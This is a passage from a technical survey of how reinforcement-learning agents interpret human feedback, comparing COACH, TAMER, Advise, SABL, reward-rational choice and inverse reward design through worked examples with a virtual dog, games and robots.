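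The virtual dog experiment is stronger evidence that feedback depends on past behavior than that it matches the advantage in particular. The advantage of something the learner always does is 0, so the formula predicts feedback of 0 for the dog that was alright all along, but the volunteers gave it −18.3. The formula also predicts the harshest feedback for the dog that had got worse, but that dog's mean of −10.8 was, if anything, milder. The volunteers may have been comparing the dog's behavior partly with its past behavior and partly with what they had been asked to teach it. The experiment also covered only one step of one task.

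### COACH

If people supply advantages, a learner can use them directly. In an actor-critic program like the one behind the prosthetic arm, the critic's verdict on each choice is an estimate of the advantage. COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans", removes the critic and puts the person in its place. After each signal f, it changes the policy's adjustable numbers θ by

Δθ = α × ∇π(s, a) × f / π(s, a)

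Here α sets the size of the change, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to move θ to make the action more likely. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction, and negative feedback moves it in the opposite one. Dividing by the action's probability corrects for how often the action is taken. A dog that steps forward eight times in ten and back the other two gets four times as many signals for stepping forward, and dividing by 0.8 and 0.2 cancels that difference.

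This division is also the key to the convergence argument. In a given state, the learner takes each action with probability π(s, a), which cancels the π(s, a) underneath. The average change, leaving out α, is therefore the sum over all actions of

∇π(s, a) × f(s, a)

If f is the action value under the current policy, then by an established theorem this sum, averaged over the states that the learner visits, points in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. The advantage works equally well because it differs from the action value only by V(s), which is the same for every action. The action probabilities must add up to 1, so any change in θ that makes one action more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount, and the V(s) terms cancel. With suitably small steps, the policy improves until it reaches a local optimum, where no small change would help, though a very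 different policy might still be better.

The return in this argument comes from the trainer's own goal, which the learner never sees, not from adding up the trainer's signals. Because of the same cancellation, if a generous trainer adds the same bonus to every signal, the bonus has no effect on COACH on average. It does have an effect if the trainer adds it only to some actions or often gives no feedback.

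The proof requires the trainer's signals to equal the action value or the advantage on average, in the right proportions, for the learner's current policy. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that this would require the trainer to "peer inside" the learner. Real trainers have to guess the policy from what they see, and often have only a few buttons to express how large an advantage is. The theorem shows that COACH suits a certain ideal trainer, but how close people come to that ideal is an empirical question. COACH stores a policy, so it shares TAMER's main limitation of not learning the goal.

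### Matching the feedback to the learner

Trainers react late and comment on only a few actions, so the practical version of COACH keeps an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recent choices. Each signal then applies to all the choices on record, most strongly to the latest. MacGlashan and colleagues first compared COACH, without a useful trace, with a simplified TAMER and with *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm that maximizes reward over time. They ran each algorithm 99 times with each of three kinds of computer-generated feedback, on a small simulated grid with a row of cells to avoid.

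| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for the task: +5 at the goal, −1 for a bad cell | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Did poorly, but learned once it had a longer trace |
| Fixed labels: the same, plus +1 for each correct action | Fell into positive cycles | Did best | Did nearly as well |
| Advantage over current behavior | Mostly floundered, and 14% of runs were still poor after 100 attempts | Started very badly, and 29% of runs never improved | Did best |

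Each algorithm did best with the kind of feedback its designers had assumed. These results don't show which kind people give. But COACH still did well with fixed labels, while TAMER did badly with relative ones, so a designer who doesn't know which kind to expect has some reason to prefer COACH.

### The TurtleBot comparison

MacGlashan and colleagues then trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose a movement every 33 milliseconds. The trainer used a game controller to give +1, −1 or a stronger +4. COACH learned five behaviors around a pink ball and a cylinder, each in less than two minutes, including the time to check the result. Three of these were following the ball, hiding from it, and approaching it from afar but backing away when close. TAMER also learned these three but failed at the other two, which combined simpler lessons.

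In one of the two tasks, the robot had to go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. The trainer taught it to approach the ball and turn away from it, then did the same with the cylinder. With COACH, the robot combined the two behaviors when both objects were present. With TAMER, training on the cylinder made the robot forget some of what it had learned about the ball, and it drifted off course.

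For the other, the trainer used a method from animal training. The robot first learned to follow the ball, and the trainer then used the ball to lure it to the cylinder and gave a single +4 for the whole approach. This worked with COACH because it applied the +4 with a trace that barely faded, so a choice made a minute earlier still counted for about 84% as much as the latest one. With the trace for ordinary signals, a choice made one second earlier counted for about 21%. TAMER spread credit only over actions from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before the signal, so it couldn't reward a long approach. That failure is little evidence about whether human labels are fixed or relative, because it results from how far back each algorithm assigns credit.

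The forgetting is more relevant to the dispute, and the researchers designed a test to isolate it. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw the ball and move forward if it saw only the cylinder. They first taught TAMER to stay by giving it a burst of rapid rewards, which added up to a strong signal, and then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed. After they rewarded it once for staying, it moved forward.

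Suppose that after the burst, TAMER predicts a reward of 10 for staying and 3 for moving forward. A single reward of 1 for staying then lowers the prediction for that action. If the prediction falls below 3, moving forward becomes the better choice. The trainer meant that staying was still right, but TAMER treats the reward as a fixed label on the action's value, so weaker praise acts as a correction. COACH doesn't have this problem, because any positive signal makes the action more likely. The original TAMER ignores silence, so the trainer could also have avoided the problem by giving no feedback at all.

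The comparison is limited because the only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how COACH worked and deliberately used the fading, graded feedback that suits it. MacGlashan and colleagues call the results qualitative and report no success rates over repeated trials. The study shows that a skilled trainer can teach a real robot quickly this way, but it didn't test whether most people could.

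### Larger tasks and more trainers

Later work combined both algorithms with deep neural networks so that they could learn from raw images. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) did this for the fixed-label reading and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. Zhang and colleagues report that the trained programs played better than their trainers. A trainer has to recognize a good throw but doesn't have to make one, so the trainer's own skill need not limit the learner.

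*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) did the same for COACH in the video game Minecraft. Deep COACH learned to walk to a gold block, and to patrol the edge of a room, from fewer than 100 feedback signals in 10 to 15 minutes. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block but needed many signals before its behavior began to change. On patrol it kept stopping, and in some trials it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. The trainers' feedback to Deep COACH diminished as the agent improved, as expected if feedback reflects the advantage. But both trainers had co-written the paper, so they knew the prediction. Arumugam and colleagues left a comparison with ordinary users to future work.

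In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) reviewed earlier studies of live feedback and found that most had fewer than ten trainers, often including the designers. They recruited 50 people with no knowledge of the algorithms for a bowling game, a treasure hunt and a game of hide-and-seek. Trainers moved a mouse pointer up and down a scale as they watched. GUIDE turned this feedback into a reward and added it to the game's reward. Ten minutes of feedback raised success rates by up to 30% over ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers also compared GUIDE with an improved Deep TAMER, but this can't settle which reading of feedback is right, because Deep TAMER learned from the human labels alone while GUIDE also used the game's reward.

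The 50 trainers' records have since provided some evidence on whether labels stay fixed. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) grouped short clips of similar behavior and found that the same trainer's scores for them varied widely, especially in the two games that required exploration. They think trainers at first reward a learner for trying and later expect it to succeed. Their plots are consistent with that, but distraction or inconsistency would also scatter the scores. The virtual dog experiment is better evidence because the researchers controlled what the trainer had seen before.

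Ji and Chen addressed this by comparing scores only within five-second windows, assuming that a trainer's standard hardly changes in that time. If a trainer scores one clip 0.6 and another 0.2 a moment later, the learner records only that the first was better. Drift in the trainer's standard over ten minutes therefore has little effect on the comparisons. A reward model trained on them guided further learning better than one trained on the raw scores, provided the trainer's feedback was good. Combining the models of many trainers gave better results in the harder games than a reward designed by experts. The system then used the model's output as a reward to maximize, so the gain came from treating the scores as relative during training, not from choosing actions short-sightedly.

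Labels can also shift for reasons unrelated to behavior. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, showed 14 people recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy, half of them failures. The robot had either a plain face on a screen or a cute one with larger eyes. People gave 1.7 times as much praise as criticism to the plain robot and 2.65 times as much to the cute one. With so few participants, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.061). Eggers and colleagues also tried a version of TAMER that randomly turns some praise into criticism when a trainer seems too generous. It did better than the original in a small simulated test with excessive praise. However, it detects generosity by checking the trainer against a reward from the environment, and TAMER was meant to let people teach without such a reward.

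## Feedback as advice about what to do

TAMER could wrongly treat weak praise as a correction because it assigned praise a magnitude. A learner can instead ignore magnitude and interpret "right" to mean that the correct policy takes this action in this state, and "wrong" to mean that it doesn't. On this view, a designer should never turn the labels into reward, because they are statements about what to do.

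*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) identifies practical problems with converting feedback into rewards. A designer who converts "yes, that's right" into a reward has to pick a number, and the trainer's words give no basis for choosing 1 over 100. Trainers also make mistakes and don't give feedback on every step, so the resulting rewards are unlikely to fit the potential-based formula, which ensures that extra rewards don't change which policy is optimal.

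Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) argue in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that if the learner maximizes total feedback, the trainer has to punish a mistake by more than all the praise the learner will collect while repairing it. The dog's trainer failed to do this, which is why the far-sighted dog kept shuttling between tiles. A trainer who gives advice only has to judge whether the step was a good one. For some tasks, advice is the only reading of feedback that makes much sense, as in a dance, where the dancer may finish in the same place whatever happens and only the steps matter.

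### How Advise turns labels into a policy

Griffith and colleagues' algorithm, Advise, describes the trainer with one number, the *consistency* C. This is the probability that a label agrees with the best policy. Suppose an action has received r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones. If the action is correct, the chance of getting those labels is C^r × (1 − C)^w. If it is incorrect, the chance is (1 − C)^r × C^w. A learner that starts out thinking the two equally likely can apply Bayes' rule and cancel the common factors, which leaves only the surplus Δ = r − w:

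P(action is correct) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Each net "right" from a trainer with consistency C multiplies the odds by C / (1 − C), which is 4 at C = 0.8. Starting from a probability of 0.5, one net "right" from that trainer gives 0.80, two give 0.94 and three give 0.98, while one net "wrong" gives 0.20. A trainer with a consistency of 0.55 would need 14 net "right" labels to reach 0.94. At C = 0.5 the labels are random and the probability stays at 0.5.

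Griffith and colleagues also assume that the trainer has only one correct action in mind for each state. So if the dog on tile 2 can only go forward or back, a "wrong" for stepping back counts exactly as much as a "right" for stepping forward.

Advise expects the environment to supply a reward as well, and a second program learns from it. That program, *Bayesian Q-learning*, keeps a range of plausible values for each action instead of a single estimate. By drawing samples from these ranges and counting how often each action comes out on top, it estimates the probability that each action is best. Advise multiplies these probabilities by the ones from the labels, then rescales them to add up to 1:

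π ∝ π(from reward) × π(from labels)

Suppose there is food in the house, but a few unlucky attempts have left the dog 70% sure that stepping back from tile 2 is better. One net "right" for stepping forward gives forward a weight of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and back a weight of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the dog goes forward with probability 0.63. A second net "right" raises this to 0.87. If the dog had been 99.9% sure that stepping back was better, the same two labels would have raised the probability of going forward only to about 0.016. The trainer has the most influence while the learner is unsure, and strong enough evidence from reward will outweigh the trainer's feedback.

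The praise is not part of the dog's return, so the dog gains nothing by going back and forth between tiles. A mild "right" after a burst of enthusiasm does no harm either, because mild and enthusiastic praise each add one to the count.

### Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on two small games. In Pac-Man, the player had to eat two food pellets on a 5 × 5 grid while avoiding a ghost. In Frogger, it had to cross a 4 × 4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. The teacher was a program, so the researchers could set its consistency C and the probability L that it would comment on a move. They compared Advise with three methods that convert each label to a number. *Reward shaping* adds the number to the game's reward. *Action biasing* adds it to the action's estimated value only when the learner chooses a move. *Control sharing* sometimes just picks the action with the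 best feedback.

Each score below is the extra reward a method earned over 300 games compared with the same learner without a teacher, as a share of the maximum possible. A score of 0 means the teacher made no difference.

| Method | Pac-Man, L = 1, C = 1 | Frogger, L = 1, C = 1 | Pac-Man, L = 0.5, C = 0.8 | Frogger, L = 0.5, C = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
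| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

With a perfect teacher who commented on every move, Advise did best in both Frogger and Pac-Man. With a teacher who commented on half the moves and was right 80% of the time, Advise still did best in Frogger, but action biasing did better in Pac-Man. Griffith and colleagues think action biasing gives feedback too much weight, which happened to help steer the learner toward the goal in Pac-Man.

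Reward shaping also led to positive cycles. In Frogger, the learner could loop endlessly whenever a label was worth more than 1 point, so the researchers had to keep the value at 1. In Pac-Man, the learner went back and forth between two neighboring squares until the ghost drove it off.

The researchers tuned the three rival methods for the perfect teacher and kept those settings for worse teachers, which put the methods at a disadvantage. But no single setting would have worked for every teacher. When a label was worth 1,000 points in Pac-Man, action biasing beat the learner without a teacher at C = 0.8 and fell far below it at C = 0.55. How many points a label should be worth depends on how reliable the teacher is, and Advise represents that reliability directly. In a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 states, Advise still helped, while the other three, with their old settings, had almost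 no effect.

Advise had the further advantage of being given the teacher's true consistency. When the researchers gave it an estimate of 0.55 for a teacher whose true consistency was 0.8, it learned little from the labels. An estimate of 1 sped up learning in these games, though Griffith and colleagues warn that overconfidence can lock in a bad policy when labels are rare. A learner can also estimate consistency as it goes, and once it knows the consistency, a teacher who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) estimated the consistency of eight simulated teachers, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, and got clearly better results than by assuming 0.8 for everyone.

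### What silence means

Advise learns nothing about the trainer's policy from a move that gets no feedback. But many dog trainers give treats for good behavior and ignore the rest, so a missing treat tells the dog that its behavior probably wasn't good. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, built this kind of inference into an algorithm called SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning).

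SABL's model of the trainer has three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. After an action that seems correct, the trainer stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise gives praise. After one that seems incorrect, the trainer stays silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise punishes. The chance of silence is then

(1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ after a correct action, and εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ after an incorrect one.

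With an error rate of 0.05, a learner that starts out undecided about an action should draw these conclusions from silence:

| Trainer's habit | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Silence after a correct action | Silence after an incorrect action | Probability that the action was correct, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on nearly everything | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Mostly praises | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
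| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

A learner seldom knows a trainer's habit in advance. A second version, I-SABL, infers it. Once explicit labels have shown which action is correct in some situations, the learner can check whether silence there tends to follow correct actions or incorrect ones. It then applies the answer everywhere. For each situation, it picks the action with the highest value of

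α × (praises − punishments) + β × (silences)

where α and β come from its current estimate of the trainer's habits, and β is negative for a trainer who mostly praises.

*Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), a fuller account of the work, shows how much people's feedback habits vary. Volunteers, many of them recruited from dog-training groups, taught a virtual dog to chase rats that came from different sides of the screen. They mostly praised correct actions and let mistakes pass in 125 of 227 training sessions, usually responded to both correct actions and mistakes in 93, and mostly punished in only six. In the first three studies on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, however, paid workers responded to both in 446 of 519 sessions. Volunteers gave the wrong feedback about 8.5% of the time, and some blamed their timing or said they had hit the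 wrong key.

In the first user study, SABL learned the task perfectly in 53% of sessions. Two algorithms that averaged feedback as a number, one modeled on TAMER and the other on Cobot, did so in 17% and 19%. This is evidence for treating feedback as labels, but the study didn't test how to interpret silence, because the researchers had set SABL to ignore it. One likely reason for the gap is that an average doesn't show how much feedback it is based on. An action that got a single mistaken +1 has an average of 1, while one with ten praises and one slip has an average of 0.82, so the averaging learner ranks the wrong action higher. SABL also counted only the last key press after each action, which let people correct themselves.

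The second study isolated the effect of learning from silence. I-SABL learned the task perfectly in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the version that ignored silence. Only 26 people finished training at least one learner, and nearly all had some experience with dogs, so they were the kind of trainers I-SABL should help most.

Misinterpreting a trainer's silence is worse than ignoring it. In tests on a simulated grid, a trainer who mostly praised needed 65 steps to teach the intended policy to a SABL learner programmed with this habit, 69 with I-SABL, and 153 with a learner that ignored silence. A learner that interpreted silence as approval failed in most runs because it treated every unpunished mistake as correct. People can also change their habits during training. One volunteer first let mistakes pass because the dog was "new" to the task, then punished them later. Neither version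 of SABL models such a change.

Cederborg and colleagues studied silence with 26 human teachers instead of simulated ones. The participants watched recordings of Pac-Man games and pressed one key for "correct action" and another for "bad action". On average they stayed silent about 30% of the time. The researchers then told half of the participants that Pac-Man would take silence as approval and the other half that it would take silence as disapproval, and showed everyone mirror images of the same recordings. A policy-shaping learner with C set to 0.7 used each set of labels over 1,000 games.

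| Source of the labels | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People with no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence meant approval | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence meant disapproval | 459 | 410 |

People did better than the simulated teacher, though the researchers had expected them to do worse. People accepted several ways of winning, whereas the simulated teacher compared every move with a single winning policy and marked any departure as wrong, even if it would also have won.

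The learner did better still when it counted silence as approval, even when the researchers had told the teachers that silence meant disapproval. But this doesn't show that people naturally mean approval by silence. The recorded moves were much better than random ones, and labeling all of them "good" worked better than labeling all of them "bad", so treating silence as approval would help a learner with such recordings whatever the teachers meant.

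### What a count of labels can't tell apart

NIPS accepted the Advise paper and published its reviews. One reviewer objected that by counting labels, the method would "essentially convert the labels to values" after all. Griffith and colleagues replied that Δ is a value only in the sense that it yields a probability, and that it never mixes with the values inside the reinforcement learning algorithm.

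The reviewer is right that Δ is a score and that the learner favors actions with higher scores, much as TAMER does. But a reward maximizer's problems come from adding up scores along a path, which Advise never does. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* accordingly groups policy shaping with COACH, as guidance that acts on the policy or its updates without adding to the reward.

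A second reviewer worried that people might be "systematically inconsistent". For example, to teach a rat to pull a chain, a trainer first rewards it for going near the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Advise would treat the withdrawn approval as noise. If a trainer says "right" ten times to an early attempt and later says "wrong" to it five times, Δ is still 5, and at C = 0.8 the learner is 99.9% sure that the action is correct. The virtual-dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues suggests that ordinary people also withdraw approval from a step once the learner has done better.

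Griffith and colleagues answered that early labels would still lead the learner to explore the right area, and that reward from the environment would then teach it the proper behavior. This works when the environment provides a reward that represents what the trainer wants. Otherwise nothing corrects the outdated labels. Random errors cancel out as labels accumulate, but repeated errors of the same kind make the learner more confident. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that someone who misjudges a move once is likely to misjudge it again.

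The assumption of one correct action per state is easier to relax. Griffith and colleagues said that Advise can allow several, but it would learn less from each label because a "right" for one action would no longer count against the others. In their tests, they had made the assumption true by taking 10 points off every equally good alternative. Cederborg's more tolerant human teachers succeeded, which suggests that a teacher who insists on one correct action loses useful information.

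### Telling the learner what to do

Telling a learner that a move was wrong rules out only that move. If the learner can move in four directions, a trainer who only evaluates may have to wait through several bad moves before there is a good one to praise. A trainer who gives advice can specify the move directly, for example by saying "go left". *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening, 2018) compared the two kinds of teaching. Twenty-four people who were not experts in machine learning each trained two agents by voice to rescue an injured person from a radiation leak in a Minecraft-like game. One agent used policy shaping and learned from remarks such as "good job" or "that is a bad idea". The other took the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right".

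People found the agent that took commands less frustrating, easier to understand, quicker to respond and more intelligent. It also took less time to train and collected more reward, though people gave both agents about the same amount of input. In a master's thesis, Kircher also found that advice worked better than evaluation in most experiments with real users.

But Krening's agents differed in more than the kind of input they received. The commanded agent kept following an instruction for several steps, stored it for every new state it passed through, and obeyed it whenever it returned to one of those states. The policy-shaping agent applied each remark to one action and weighed it against its own experience. It also relied on software to guess whether a spoken remark was positive or negative, which the commands didn't require. The study therefore shows that people preferred one complete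 system to the other, but not how much of that preference was due to the commands themselves.

The difference in obedience affects what advice means. In one simulation, the shortest rescue route took 10 steps and earned 102 points but passed close to the radiation, while a safer route took 12 steps and earned 100. Krening's agent took the safer route because its simulated adviser had told it to, and it would have kept doing so however many points it lost. With policy shaping, a learner that became sure enough about the points would eventually override the trainer and take the short route. Griffith and colleagues see the trainer as helping the learner find the policy that earns the most reward, whereas Krening sees the reward as something a researcher wrote in advance and the person giving instructions as the one who knows how the task should be done.

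### From one state to another

By themselves, neither labels nor commands generalize well to other states. If the trainer has not labeled an action in some state, Δ is 0 and Advise gives the action a probability of 0.5, however many labels neighboring states have received. In a large task, the learner will spend most of its time in states that nobody has commented on. Krening's agent keeps applying instructions at later time steps, but in simulations this sometimes left it pushing against a wall.

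In *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces (Student Abstract)*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021) trained a neural network on labeled states to predict which actions would be correct in unlabeled ones. They tested it on a simulated two-jointed arm with a simulated teacher. When all the labels were correct, the learner performed 16% better with the teacher than without. When 75% or 60% of the labels were correct, the difference was not statistically significant. *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance* (2021) replaces the labels with sentences, on the view that language should help the learner apply advice across many states.

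Loftin and colleagues used a different shortcut on their simulated grid, which had 225 squares. They told the learner that the trainer wanted it to reach one of 48 possible squares, perhaps while avoiding one or both of two kinds of obstacle. This left 192 policies to choose between, each the best way to pursue one of those aims. A "wrong" on one square counted against every destination for which that move would have been right, so it affected what the learner would do on squares it had never visited. With a trainer who commented on nearly every move, I-SABL identified the intended policy after about 44 steps. The learner could generalize from labels on single moves because it assumed that the trainer had a goal.

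## Feedback as noisy evidence about a goal

On Loftin and colleagues' simulated grid, the learner treated each label as evidence about the trainer's destination, so a "wrong" on one square changed what it did on squares it had never visited. The evidence reading extends this idea to anything a person does around a machine. People press keys, push robot arms aside, unplug machines and write reward functions because they want something, so each act is evidence about a goal the learner can't observe, though that evidence may be sparse or mistaken.

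### From a choice to a goal

A learner needs a rule that connects a shove or a key press to a goal. Jeon and colleagues propose one rule for all such signals, which they call *reward-rational choice*. It treats every signal as a choice from a set of options, even if the person never thought of it that way. When someone compares two clips, the clips are the options, and the learner can see both. A person who switches off a robot also chooses between two options, because they could have left it running.

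A reward function scores robot behavior, so it has no score for a person pressing a button. The designer must also supply a *grounding*, written ψ, which translates each of the person's options into robot behavior. Leaving the robot on stands for whatever it was about to do. Switching it off stands for the same movement up to that moment, followed by standing still. If the person switches the robot off, the learner can conclude that they probably preferred it standing still to what it was about to do.

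The conclusion is only probable because people make mistakes. Jeon and colleagues assume that the person is *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its reward:

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

Here c is the chosen option, r(ψ(c)) is the total reward of the behavior it stands for, and the sum runs over all options c′. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the best option. If one of two options has a reward higher by 1, the person picks it half the time when β is 0, 88% of the time when β is 2, and more than 99% of the time when β is 5. Mistakes are more common when the options' rewards are closer. With β at 2 and a difference of only 0.1, the person picks the better option 55% of the time.

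Jeon and colleagues justify the formula with Herbert Simon's idea that people *satisfice*, or settle for an option that is good enough. If a designer knows only how far a person's choices fall short of the best on average, many patterns of choice would fit. The Boltzmann formula gives the pattern that adds the least further information (the one with the highest entropy), and each average shortfall corresponds to one value of β. This makes the formula a reasonable default for someone who knows nothing else about the person, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

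The learner then applies Bayes' rule:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) × P(r)

If β is very large, the learner discards every reward function under which some other option would have been better, and keeps the rest.

### What different signals rule out

To add a new kind of signal, a designer has to specify its options and their grounding. Jeon and colleagues do this for most of the signals that earlier researchers had used, including these:

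| Signal | Options | Behavior each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips on the screen | The clips themselves |
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | The path itself |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Switching off | Switch off, or do nothing | Stop and stay put, or carry on as planned |
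| Praise or punishment | Praise, or punish | What the robot did, or what the person expected it to do |

In one example, a robot has to cross a room with a rug. It doesn't know how much the person cares about reaching the far side, keeping off the rug and keeping the rug clean. If the person compares two paths that both reach the far side and prefers the one around the rug, the robot can discard every reward function that favors walking on the rug. It learns nothing about how much the person values reaching the far side, because both paths get there. A demonstration of the same path rules out more, because the person could also have stopped short or brushed the rug's edge but didn't.

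The learner knows which options a person chose between in a comparison, but has to guess them for a demonstration. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because they noticed only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, fuller bag will conclude that the shopper likes paying more for fewer peanuts. In the worst kind of case that Freedman and colleagues identified, the learner's estimate moves strongly toward the opposite of the true goal.

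### What three praises mean to the dog

Praise fits the rule less obviously than a comparison does. Jeon and colleagues ground it in what the person expected, citing the virtual-dog experiment in which people judged the same step differently after good and bad behavior. On this view, praise means "this beats what I expected", and its probability is

P(praise) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap))

where the gap is the reward of what the learner did minus the reward of what the person expected.

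Suppose the dog considers two hypotheses equally likely. Its owner may want it in the house, or may merely want it on the path. Let β be 2. If the owner wants the dog in the house, a forward step beats expectation by 1, so the probability of praise is 0.88. If the owner only wants it on the path, a forward step is no better than expected, and the probability of praise is 0.50. After one praise, the probability of the house hypothesis is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.50), or about 0.64. After two it is 0.76, and after three it is

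0.88³ / (0.88³ + 0.50³) ≈ 0.85

Suppose a backward step falls short of expectation by 1 under the house hypothesis and by 0 under the path hypothesis. The probabilities of scolding are then 0.88 and 0.50, the same as for praise, so a scolding moves the dog's belief just as far. This dog therefore has no reason to shuttle between tiles 2 and 3, because the one praise and one scolding from each round trip would both make it more confident that it should be indoors.

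Suppose someone blocks tile 3, and the dog knows of a side gate that also leads to the house. Using the gate is worth 1 if the owner wants the dog indoors and −1 if the owner wants it to keep to the path. If the two goals were equally likely, the expected value would be 0. After three praises it is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, so the dog should use the gate.

Dogs that learned from the same signals under the other readings would have no reason to look for another way in. Labels and policies don't represent the house, and a dog that treats the trainer's signals as rewards to maximize has rewards for steps on the path but none for the gate. Reward maximizers did find a detour in Knox and Stone's maze, but their task restarted whenever they reached the goal.

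The answer of 0.85 depends on the trainer's expectations, which change. Once the trainer is used to seeing the dog walk forward, the gap is 0 under both hypotheses and further praise carries no information. A dog that keeps assuming a gap of 1 will become too confident. With a gap of 0, the formula also oddly predicts that the trainer will punish the dog half the time for doing exactly what the trainer expected. Real trainers often say nothing, but the formula leaves out silence unless the designer adds it as an option.

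The virtual-dog experiment shows the same weakness. Volunteers who had seen only "alright" behavior still punished the next alright step. If they expected more of the same, this counts against the praise formula, as it did against the advantage. The formula can still fit if they expected the shortest route. But it predicts very little if a designer can choose the expectation after seeing the data, so the designer has to say beforehand what people will compare the behavior with.

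### The other readings as human models

Each of the earlier readings also assumes something about how people produce signals, and Bayes' rule makes that assumption explicit. Treating the trainer's numbers as the reward assumes that the trainer reports the true reward of each step without error. TAMER moves its prediction toward each signal, which is roughly the right update if signals equal a fixed value plus random noise.

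Advise fits this model almost exactly. Suppose the correct action always beats the alternative by the same amount d. A Boltzmann-rational trainer then labels it "right" with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)), which is Advise's consistency C. A consistency of 0.8 corresponds to βd ≈ 1.39. Advise follows Bayes' rule when it multiplies the odds that an action is correct by C / (1 − C) for each net "right" label. SABL adds silence as a third possible response with its own probabilities. COACH's assumption is close to the praise formula, since the gap resembles the advantage if the trainer expects the learner's usual behavior.

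This lets researchers use data to address part of the dispute, by checking which model best predicts the signals people give. But the methods still differ in what they infer. Advise infers which action is correct in one state, whereas a learner that infers what the owner wants can apply the answer in any state. COACH infers neither, since it adjusts a policy directly. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that they had to modify some of the original methods, including those for reward and punishment, to express them all with one formula.

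### When the signal is a reward function

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, argues that even a reward function a programmer writes by hand is only evidence about what the programmer wants. In its example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a pot of gold. She expects dirt and grass, so she rewards reaching the gold and makes dirt preferable to grass. The robot later comes to lava, which Alice never thought about. Her reward function doesn't penalize lava, so a robot that maximizes that function drives straight into the lava.

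Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to pick a reward function that leads to good behavior in the setting they have in mind. If w̃ stands for the stated reward function, w for the true one and M̃ for that setting, then

P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward, under w, of what the robot does in M̃ when it follows w̃)

The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer w from w̃. Suppose it considers three possible rewards for a square of lava: −10, 0 and +10. Alice's yard contained no lava, so all three would have rewarded the same behavior there, and her reward function is equally probable under each. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from her reward function. It does learn a good deal about dirt and grass, because those affected its route in the yard.

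Computing this exactly is hard because the robot would have to solve a planning problem for every reward function Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the answer by having the robot work out what it would do in Alice's yard under her stated reward, then treat that behavior as if Alice had demonstrated it β times. β is larger when the robot trusts Alice's skill at writing rewards more.

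A robot that is unsure whether lava's reward is −10, 0 or +10 can still walk into it. The average is 0, so a robot that plans with the average reward behaves as if lava were harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot plan for the worst case among the reward functions it still considered plausible, which here means treating lava as −10. Worst-case planning needs a point of comparison, because the zero of a reward scale is arbitrary. They got the best results by comparing each square with what the robot would typically have met in training, so that an unsure robot falls back on familiar behavior.

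They tested this in simulated grids where 5% of the squares were lava. When the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. It also handled a case where two sensors that had always matched in training gave conflicting readings for certain squares. A robot that took its reward literally went to squares that registered as the target on the sensor used in its reward. The robot that inferred its designer's intent couldn't tell which sensor the designer had meant to reward, so it went to a target that registered on both.

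In a harder version, the robot saw 50 numbers for each square and had no indicator for lava. It still avoided lava when the researchers had fitted the stated reward directly to those numbers. Every method did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that could label squares only as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labeled lava as the target, which misled the literal robot. The inferring robot had to reason from behavior planned on the classifier's labels instead of on the numbers, so it had more trouble estimating the reward and its own uncertainty about it.

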